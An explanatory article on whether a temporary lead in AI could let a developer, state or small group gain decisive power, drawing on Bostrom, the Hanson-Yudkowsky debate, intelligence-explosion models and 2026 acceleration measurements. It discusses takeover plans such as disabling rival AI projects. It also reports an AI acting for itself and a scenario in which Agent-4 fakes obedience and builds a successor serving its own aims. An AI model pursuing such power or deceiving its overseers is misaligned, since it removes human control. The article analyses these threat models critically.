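# Acting on a temporary technological lead: how a small group might use one, and how long it lasts

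## What a short window of advantage is

A window of advantage is a period in which one developer, one state or a few people inside either can use a technology before anyone else can match or block them. Most technological leads end when rivals copy, buy or reinvent the invention, and the first holder keeps some money and prestige. For decades, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether the holder of a lead in AI could instead use a few months' head start to decide who holds power for a very long time. Some expect AI that improves AI to turn a small lead into an enormous one. Others expect the knowledge to leak and rivals to react long before the leader can use a clever system to control armies and economies.

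Suppose that in January a laboratory finishes an AI system that can break into almost any computer network, and its nearest rival is seven months behind. The laboratory's leaders have a plan to disable every competing AI project. The plan needs four months of preparation and one month to carry out. They can begin now, wait for a better system, or not act on the plan at all.

A seven-month lead may be far too short for a five-month plan. The rival now knows that such a system is possible and has hired two of the people who built it, so it might catch up in only four months. A government with no comparable AI could also notice the preparations after one month and seize the building a month later.

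### The condition for acting in time

The laboratory in this example is the leader, the developer or state with the most capable technology, and anyone behind it is a follower. The leader's action time, *A*, is how long it needs to prepare and carry out a decisive action. The action can succeed only if

$$A < W, \qquad W = \min(M, B).$$

*W* is the window. *M* is the time until the fastest rival can match the capability behind the action, and *B* is the time until somebody can block the action by other means. *B* includes both the delay before anyone discovers the advance and the time they then need to respond. In the January case, *A* is five months, *M* is four and *B* is two. The seven-month figure isn't used in the calculation. The window therefore lasts two months, which is shorter than *A*, so the plan fails.

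The same inequality applies in reverse to a rival, whose response window is the time it has to discover an advance and respond before it is too late. If the leader prepares openly, the response window is roughly the whole action time. If the leader can hide the four months of preparation, the rival has one month.

If a leader waits *t* months for a better system, the wait plus the action time *A*(*t*) must be shorter than the window *W*, counted from today: *t* + *A*(*t*) < *W*. Waiting helps only while each month of delay shortens the action time by more than a month, unless the leader's further progress also holds its rivals back. The leader has to guess at every term, and if it overestimates *W*, it can start a conflict it cannot finish.

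The inequality separates four questions that people often conflate when arguing about AI races: how big the lead is, how fast it closes, what its holder can do with it and who can respond. A big lead may not enable anything decisive. For example, a laboratory could be years ahead in predicting the weather and have no plan, at any *A*, that would give it power over anyone. A modest lead in breaking into networks might let its holder do a good deal, perhaps even carry out a pivotal act, which is a single action by the holder of advanced AI meant to end the danger from everyone else's AI. Those who can respond often include people with no AI of their own, since soldiers, courts and power companies can all stop a project without understanding how it works.

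### Gap, lag and catch-up time

A technological lead can be measured in at least three ways. Suppose the leader's best AI system scores 100 points on some test and a follower's scores 70. The capability gap, meaning how much more the leader's systems can do now, is 30 points. If the leader passed 70 six months ago, the calendar lag is six months. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach 100 if the leader stopped there. It can differ between followers with the same gap and lag. A follower that can imitate the leader's methods and gains 10 points a month needs three months, while one that is short of computer chips and gains 2.5 points a month needs a year.

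Catch-up time matters most for the inequality. A follower that wants to match an action has to reach the level at which the action became possible. That level stays the same even if the leader moves on, unless the leader uses the extra time to build defences that raise it. People quote calendar lag more often because it needs only two dates and so is much easier to measure. It equals catch-up time only when the follower retraces the leader's path at the leader's old pace.

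Followers usually benefit from diffusion, the flow of knowledge from leader to follower through publication, staff moves, imitation or theft. Some channels are specific to AI. One is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so rivals can learn part of what a system does just by buying access to it. Another is the release of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, which gives followers a starting point. The closer these models are to the frontier, the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date, the less followers have left to catch up on.

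### Bostrom's comparison

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that a lead in AI could be decisive in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [the leading project] to achieve complete world domination". By this definition, a country that wins a war or a company that corners a market does not have such an advantage.

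As a first approximation, Bostrom says that whether the leading project would clear it depends on the usual lag between competing projects and the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. He estimated the lag from the superpowers' races for bombs, satellites and missiles, where it ranged from a few months to a few years. A takeoff lasting hours, days or weeks would be shorter than that lag, so the first project would almost certainly finish before the second began, and would probably be the only one ahead. If takeoff took many years or decades, several projects would probably go through it together, and none need ever be far enough ahead. A takeoff of moderate speed could go either way.

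Two projects can overlap, though, and still differ greatly in capability. Bostrom's example is a takeoff that lasts one year, with the leader six months ahead. The AI takes nine months to go from the human level to the "crossover", the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but the follower, which started in month 6, reaches the crossover only in month 15. For three months the leader has a superintelligence while the follower has a system that still depends mainly on human engineers. Bostrom compares the pair to cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens once the first one passes the top and starts downhill.

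The length of the leader's advantage in this example depends on how much the follower can learn from the leader. If it learns nothing, the follower finishes in month 18, which gives the leader six months of sole possession. If learning from the leader lets the follower reach the crossover in only six months, it finishes in month 15 and the leader has three months of sole possession. If the follower needs only three months to reach the crossover, the leader has none. Bostrom discussed this effect and gave reasons why it might weaken. A follower too far behind may no longer understand or be able to use what the leader discovers, and a leader far enough ahead might also stop its discoveries from leaking or sabotage its competitors.

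Even if we accept the lag, the comparison estimates only *W*, not *A*. Bostrom quickly concluded that a superintelligence three months ahead would have an opportunity to disable the other projects, which assumes that it could act on the world in weeks. That may be right, but it needs its own evidence. The historical lags are also an uncertain guide, because most come from projects that needed new facilities and equipment. Bostrom thought large software projects might be a closer analogy but found their lags hard to state, because software comes out in instalments and competing products rarely do quite the same thing.

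In the discussion under Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Christiano imagined a company whose share of the world's resources suddenly rises from 0.01% to 90% because the one thing it owns has become the thing that matters. The jump has to be unexpected as well as fast, since others would prepare for it if they had enough warning. Christiano thought this not too likely, and even less likely if people communicated clearly about what was coming. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, argues that more gradual progress could also produce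 such an advantage.

### Where the idea came from

Bostrom was adding to an old discussion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and he called the resulting feedback an "intelligence explosion". His argument was about speed, and it left open whether one project or a hundred would share in the explosion.

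Eric Drexler introduced the idea of a race, though for a different technology. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described assemblers, machines that would build products molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. A state with the first assemblers could multiply its weapons faster than any ordinary arms industry, so it would matter greatly who the "leading force" was and how it used its lead.

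The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky then debated this at length on their shared blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

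Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools, shares nothing, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson compared it to Douglas Engelbart's team, which built early versions of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing and demonstrated them in 1968. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone how computers could help people build better computers, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and that a closed group cuts itself off from those insights. According to Hanson, unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen the winner's margin in a technology race, while leaks, shared standards and competitors' need for each other's products narrow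 it.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list and thought AI belonged at its extreme end. Engelbart's tools had not changed the engineers' brains, he argued, but an AI able to rewrite its own design would improve its own ability to make improvements, which nothing in economic history had done. Hanson found the implied speed hardest to believe, because the AI's improvement would have to take far less time than "team lead times and reaction times". In the terms used here, he doubted that *A* could fall so far below *M* and *B*.

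Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether expecting a decisive lead helps bring one about. Hanson warned that any large technology becomes a total war once enough people treat it as one, and that a project that announces plans to take over the world could provoke serious conflict even if it has no hope of succeeding. Yudkowsky replied with three possible landscapes. In a smooth one, nobody can take everything, even if nobody shares discoveries. In a steeper one, a project that keeps its discoveries to itself can pull ahead by compound growth, and sharing prevents this. In one with cliffs, even if participants share everything up to some date, the next discovery gives one of them the option of taking over. Self-fulfilling prophecies are possible only in the second landscape, where Yudkowsky put nanotechnology. He put AI in the third.

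This helps sort later disagreements, since a treaty to share research would do a lot of good in the second landscape and much less in the third. Neither side could show in 2008 which landscape AI was in. They were arguing about which past events an AI that redesigns itself resembles, and no such AI had existed.

The idea has since moved from blogs into strategy papers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls its present form the "dominance doctrine" and breaks it into steps. First, AI takes over most AI research, so a small lead helps produce a larger one. The leader then uses the resulting systems to develop new weapons and defences. Finally, it uses these, or the threat of them, to shut down everyone else's programmes with little loss to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the writers the paper quotes, holds that in a rapid intelligence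 explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive". The paper also describes a rival view, the "replacement doctrine", according to which AI will take over a large share of human work without ever giving one actor the military means to prevail over all others. Each step of the dominance doctrine takes time, and the times add up on the *A* side of the inequality.

### Who the small group might be

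Whether a group is small depends on whom we count. Bostrom distinguished the people who build a system from the people who control whether, how and when it is built. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, mostly construction workers and building operators. They answered to the US military, which answered to the government, which answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. If we count everyone in that chain of control, a state can be a large group even when very few of its officials know about the project.

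A state also starts with assets that a company lacks. When readers of Bostrom's chapter raised the American atomic monopoly, Grace replied that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside it would have found domination much harder. A company would have to acquire force or do without it, while subject to a government that can seize its buildings. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to takeoff. In 2014, it was doubtful whether they would notice in time. Bostrom did not rule out even a lone hacker running such a project, but he wrote before the leading systems needed enormous computing centres, which are hard to hide and expensive to copy.

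A faction inside a company or a government might borrow the institution's resources, as coup plotters borrow an army. How long its advantage lasts depends on colleagues outside the faction as well as on foreign rivals. Its members also have reason to fear each other. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that conspirators must worry about "being overthrown by some smaller coalition of insiders".

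The last candidate is an AI system acting for itself. Bostrom argued that it might keep secrets better than any human organisation, since its parts need not have separate interests and it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire. Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance doctrine excludes this case by assuming that the operators of a superintelligence can keep it under control. If they cannot, the laboratory that wins the race has given the temporary advantage to its own system, and has to respond as one of the followers.

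## How automated AI research could turn a lead of months into a large gap

The dominance doctrine begins with AI taking over AI research. If that happens, a follower could stay three months behind the leader while the gap in their capabilities grows, because the leader would make more progress in each three months than in the three before.

In the feedback loop, an AI system writes code, proposes changes to how a laboratory trains its models, and runs experiments to test them. Some of the changes work, so the laboratory gets a better model from the same chips or runs more copies of the old one. It then uses these systems for the next round. If the loop sustains itself without new hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes two ways that better algorithms feed back into research. They affect how easily researchers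 find the next ones, and they produce more capable models, which do better research.

The feedback loop from AI improving AI research stays weak while people still have to do part of the work. If AI does nine-tenths of a project instantly and people need their usual time for the last tenth, the project takes a tenth as long, and faster AI can't shorten it further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two kinds of progress, in which AI either becomes more efficient at tasks it already does or takes over tasks that only humans could do before. If research needs every task, efficiency gains eventually stop helping unless the human share keeps shrinking.

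### The returns parameter

Suppose that AI does all the research. Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a laboratory gets from a fixed stock of chips, so that the research workforce grows in proportion to *S*. The returns parameter *r* is the number of times *S* doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. Software efficiency then grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S^{\,1-1/r},$$

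where *k* sets the starting pace. Two forces pull against each other here. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but each improvement also enlarges the workforce looking for them. When *r* is above 1 the workforce wins and each doubling comes sooner than the last. When *r* is below 1 progress slows down, even though AI is doing all the work. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 0.79 times as long if *r* is 1.5 and twice as long if *r* is 0.5.

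In this example, the leader's first doubling takes three months. A follower starts the same loop three months later, learns nothing from the leader and improves along the same path. The table shows the software efficiency of each, starting from 1, with the ratio of the leader's to the follower's in brackets.

| Months since the leader automated research | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
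| 3 | 2 against 1 (2×) | 2 against 1 (2×) | 2 against 1 (2×) |
| 6 | 3 against 2 (1.5×) | 4 against 2 (2×) | 4.9 against 2 (2.5×) |
| 9 | 4 against 3 (1.3×) | 8 against 4 (2×) | 18 against 4.9 (3.7×) |
| 12 | 5 against 4 (1.25×) | 16 against 8 (2×) | 187 against 18 (10×) |

The leader is three months ahead in every cell. After a year, that lead gives it a 25% advantage if *r* is 0.5 and a tenfold advantage if *r* is 1.5. The result is quite sensitive to *r*. At 1.2, which also counts as explosive, the leader is only 2.9 times ahead after a year. When *r* is 1.5, *S* becomes infinite in the fifteenth month under the equation. Something has to stop the growth before then, so the last row probably overstates the leader's advantage.

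Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo making the same point about a model of time leads that omitted the loop. He said adding it would make the gap "grow even bigger very quickly". But the follower in the table still reaches 187 three months after the leader does, so the loop does not lengthen *M*, the time until a rival can match the leader. It helps the leader by shortening *A*, the action time, and only if a tenfold software advantage lets the leader finish within three months something that would otherwise have taken much longer.

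A review of the debate, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), reports that Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Those estimates come from years when laboratories were also buying many more chips, whereas a software-only explosion would have to happen without that growth in hardware.

### How fast and how large an explosion might be

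The research group Forethought has produced the most detailed estimates. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued that the feedback loop of AI improving AI is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create much better ones within months, using the same chips. It left open how far the improvement would go.

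Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to answer that for Forethought in 2025. They started from the day a laboratory deploys AI that can do all its AI research, held the chips fixed, and ran many simulations with three uncertain inputs. The first was the immediate speed-up in software progress, which they put between 2 and 32 times, with a middle value of 8. The second was *r*, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The third was how far software could improve before hitting fundamental limits, which they put between six and sixteen factors of ten. They also assumed that research gets steadily harder as the limits approach.

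Overall, they guessed that the explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from hardware and software together.

If progress is spread evenly over the year, a three-month lead is worth nine months of ordinary progress when three years of progress happen in one year, and two and a half years when ten do. A nine-month lead is not obviously decisive. OpenAI arguably had a lead of about that size with GPT-4 in 2023, and it gave OpenAI no power over its rivals. No modern AI developer has had a lead of two and a half years. So the 20% figure for ten years of progress may matter more to someone worried about a takeover than the 60% figure for three years.

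The range for the limits is the weakest of the three inputs. Davidson got it largely by asking people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, and called the answers especially speculative. Some readers thought the range too narrow, which would mean the model gives extreme outcomes too little weight. Training time, however, is a reason to expect less extreme outcomes, because a laboratory gets the full benefit of many discoveries only after it trains a new model with them, which can take months. Forethought thinks there are plausible ways to reduce this delay, though not to remove it entirely.

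Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that the type of explosion affects who ends up with power. A software explosion needs only the chips that a developer already has, so it would probably concentrate power in one country or company. If AI also has to improve chip designs and build more chip factories, the gains spread over many firms and countries. The argument that a small group could turn a short lead into a large gap therefore relies heavily on software improvements being enough on their own.

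### Whether computing power sets the pace

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, gave this as the main objection to a software explosion in a post that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes. If experiments and researchers' thinking are complements, like cars and drivers, then extra thinking speeds up progress only until the laboratory can't run enough experiments to keep up. Epoch added that nobody had a good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other.

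Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour can replace compute in research. Suppose the two start out equally important, and AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, total research effort rises by a factor of 1.98, and even infinite labour would only double it. If σ is 2.58, effort rises about 35-fold.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out how σ affects the loop. When σ is above 1, an explosion needs only *r* above 1, as in the simple equation. When σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its share of research. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case even a fixed team of humans could set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so whether an explosion is plausible depends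 on σ.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily computing and researchers can replace each other, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. Using raw computing, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means the two replace each other easily. But the biggest models also grew, which made experiments near their scale more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

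The two estimates use the same companies and years but lead to opposite conclusions. The data aren't good enough to show which is right, mainly because the companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate in particular, because it assumes a fixed number of frontier experiments.

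The main question is whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the largest models. Those who expect an explosion reply that good researchers learn a lot from small tests, choose their tests better and waste fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu allowed for this skill, but it doesn't change their condition for an explosion if it stays constant. The reply therefore works only if AI keeps getting better at learning from small experiments. That seems quite possible for a system that is improving at research in general, but nobody has shown that it happens.

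*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assumes the middle case, σ = 1, and gives computing two-thirds of the weight in research. This cuts the returns to labour by about a factor of three, to below 1. An *r* of 1.5 becomes 0.5, which moves the leader from the last column of the table to the first. The essay proposes that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare what they discover, which would be far better evidence than company accounts.

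For someone with a three-month lead, though, it may not matter much whether growth is explosive. What matters is how much bottlenecks limit the speedup. If unlimited AI labour could make total progress at most ten times faster, growth would not be explosive in the mathematical sense, but three months would still cover two and a half years of ordinary progress. If the limit were two times, three months would cover six months of ordinary progress.

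### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story of such a lead. It describes, month by month, a fictional American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI.

In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, and DeepCent catches up a little. OpenBrain uses its next system, Agent-3, mostly for its own research. By March, 200,000 copies of it are writing code, and algorithmic progress is about four times as fast as it would be with humans alone. By September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. They speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only about 50, because they don't have enough computing power for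 their experiments. The scenario therefore includes a severe compute bottleneck, but assumes that progress can be very fast despite it.

DeepCent is then two months behind. At 50 times the old pace, two months brings as much algorithmic progress as more than eight years did before. Both sides understand this, and the story has two endings that depend on what OpenBrain does next. Agent-4 has aims of its own and only pretends to be obedient. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain and the US government decide that DeepCent is too close for them to slow down. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve its own aims, so the humans lose control of the lead they were protecting. In the "slowdown" ending, the government gives OpenBrain other American companies' chips, and the extra margin lets the company return to a safer design while staying ahead. In both endings, the stronger American system eventually makes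 a deal with the weaker Chinese one.

In the story, the lag decides the outcome because of three assumptions: the multiplier reaches 50, a system with eight extra years of progress can quickly turn that progress into power, and DeepCent cannot steal the later systems as it stole Agent-2. The story illustrates these assumptions but is not evidence for them. Drexler, whom Issawiki also quotes, found it "extremely implausible" that high-level AI would arrive without earlier systems that a capable group could use to decisive effect. If he is right, the rivals would have strong tools of their own well before the last months of the race.

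The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has revised its dates several times. In November 2025 it added a note that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project said in a comment that the shortfall was partly due to its overestimate of how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025.

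The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines slightly again. It also added the delay for training new models to the forecast, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

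### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Until recently, the best evidence on whether AI speeds up research came from randomised trials of individual programmers. The evaluation group METR found that early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models speed them up, but that the trials no longer worked well. Some developers refused to do certain tasks without AI, and others ran several agents at once, so nobody could say how long any one task took.

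For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews with its staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In the team's central measurement, progress on an index that combines many benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The team guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

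These figures are highly uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the index includes other developers' models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Changes of method can also speed up progress without automated researchers. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. METR thought that causes other than AI probably also contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

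Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company in the lead has good reason to do this, but it leaves governments and rivals unsure how fast the company is moving. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an earlier example. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

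Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Capability grows through both better software and more training compute, so if software alone causes the doubling, software progress has to speed up by more than a factor of two, perhaps two and a half or three. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If these matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or between four and nine times given the uncertainty about that speed-up. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, which raises the required increase in labour to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

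That agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and Cotra had to assume a value for σ. But if METR is even roughly right about the cause, the lower of Whitfill and Wu's estimates can't describe the present, because under that estimate extra labour would have achieved almost nothing. Bottlenecks could still appear later. METR saw no obvious one that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

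Other measurements are also consistent with AI helping to build better AI while people remain involved. Anthropic calculates that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI do three days of work for every day of work by a human researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge the results, and the company expects overall progress to increase more slowly than its output of code and experiments.

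METR's report changed the *AI 2027* team's forecasts more than anything else had that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in their scenario. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several use the same Anthropic data and so don't independently confirm each other. A forecast that changed this much after one heavily redacted report could also easily change again.

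If AI progress runs at twice its old pace, a three-month lag covers six months of ordinary progress, well short of the eight years in *AI 2027*. The gap widens even if every developer speeds up equally. The lag in months would grow only if the leader's AI helped the leader more than rivals' AI helped them, for instance because the leader kept its best system for its own research. It may be hard to keep that system from rivals. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

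## Why a lead measured in time shrinks as progress speeds up

A follower's lag in months stays the same at any pace of progress only if each developer relies only on its own research. If both also draw on the same public research, a burst of public discoveries moves both forward at once, and the lag shrinks. Daniel Kokotajlo missed this in 2019 when he argued that one project could come to dominate the world even in a gradual takeoff, though he later found the mistake himself.

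### The argument of 2019

Christiano expected AI to bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Many people concluded that several projects would always be close behind the front-runner and coalitions would keep it in check. In his AI Impacts essay, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast but still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

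He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have beaten the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought fighter planes could shoot down planes thirty years older until they ran out of ammunition. No great power ever got thirty years ahead of all the others, but one that did could have taken over. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the same advantage requires a lead of only 3 to 0.3 years (about four months).

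Kokotajlo thought leads of this size were common, and that a gap of about a year between technology projects was normal. The leader would still have to keep its lead through a takeoff lasting several years. To show how it could, he imagined projects that discover innovations and either publish or hoard them. Each project can use everything public plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, so its hoard grows fastest. It can stay ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined, because it also uses what the others publish.

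Hoarding technology works only if the secrets don't leak. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but Kokotajlo thought that secrets leak much more from a whole economy than from one company. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

The claim about war is weaker than the argument requires. Readers objected that the Germany of 1939, moved back to 1910, would have lost its foreign suppliers and run out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that it would have conquered western Europe first and used the industry there. The thirty-year figure also comes from great powers, which already held a sizeable share of the world's wealth, so a lead that wins a war for one of them might do much less for a company. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about one part in 100,000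 of the world economy, and it would have to double almost sixteen times to reach half.

### Counting the lead in ideas or in years

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and that such leads were common. His mistake was in arguing that the leader would keep its lead. He had shown that the leader's advantage in hoarded ideas would grow, but had treated this as an advantage in years.

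Suppose the leader has kept 100 ideas to itself and its rival has kept 10, so the lead is 90 ideas. If the rival gains 30 ideas a year, it needs three years to gain 90. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 300 a year and needs only about four months. The lead in time has shrunk even though nobody has stolen anything and the leader still has its 90 extra ideas. To be three years ahead at the new pace, it would need a lead of 900 ideas.

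Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car passes every point three seconds after the first. This represents projects that each make all their own progress. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that blows on both cars at once, they gain speed together, so the distance between them hardly changes while the time between them falls. Cars 30 metres apart are three seconds apart at 10 metres a second, and one second apart at 30 metres a second.

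The hoarding model gives a formula for this if the leader and its rival do equally productive research. Let *f* be the share of the leader's new ideas that it discovers in-house, and let *s* be the factor by which progress has sped up. The leader's extra ideas help only with its in-house work, so its lead grows at a fraction *f* of the rate at which total knowledge grows:

$$\text{lead in ideas} = D_0\,s^{f}, \qquad \text{lead in time} = L_0\,s^{f-1},$$

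where *D*₀ and *L*₀ are the lead at the start. The table begins with 90 ideas, or three years, and speeds progress up tenfold.

| Share of new ideas discovered in-house | Lead in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 900 | 3 years |
| 30% | 180 | 7 months |
| 10% | 113 | 4.5 months |
| 0% | 90 | 3.6 months |

Kokotajlo estimates that the necessary lead with a tenfold speed-up is three years, and only a leader that makes all its own progress still has that much. If a leader draws 90% of its new ideas from public work, its lead grows by 23 ideas but shrinks by more than two and a half years. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

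One reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas, in which case a shorter lead in clock time would not matter. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and admitted that his model was rough. But the argument still fails when the lead is counted in ideas, because a lead of 113 ideas is far short of the 900 in thirty years of progress at the old pace. Clock time also matters because if the lead falls from three years to 4.5 months, the action time has to fall below 4.5 months too. Writing software might speed up that much, but training soldiers or winning over officials probably would not.

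Another reader thought that the essay's conclusion still held after the correction. Kokotajlo agreed that a gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage, but said that his main argument for it had been overturned and now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". Faster progress shortens everybody's lead more when progress is spread more evenly across the world. He still thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely with AI than it had been in the past.

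### A company with 30% of the research

Kokotajlo made one exception, for a single corporation that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He thought that share would probably be enough. The 30% row in the table doesn't contradict him, because it assumes a rival that does just as much research. A company much bigger than its rivals can build up a lead even if they all read the same papers.

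Suppose the world discovers 300 ideas a year. The leader discovers 90 of them and its nearest rival discovers 15, and both keep theirs secret while everyone else publishes. The lead grows by 75 ideas a year, so it takes almost eleven years to get from 90 ideas to 900. If the world discovers 3,000 ideas a year and the shares stay the same, it takes thirteen months. So a 30% share of discoveries could be enough at the upper end of Christiano's range, where progress is 100 times faster, but at the lower end the takeoff would have to last a decade. In both cases the leader must keep all its discoveries secret throughout.

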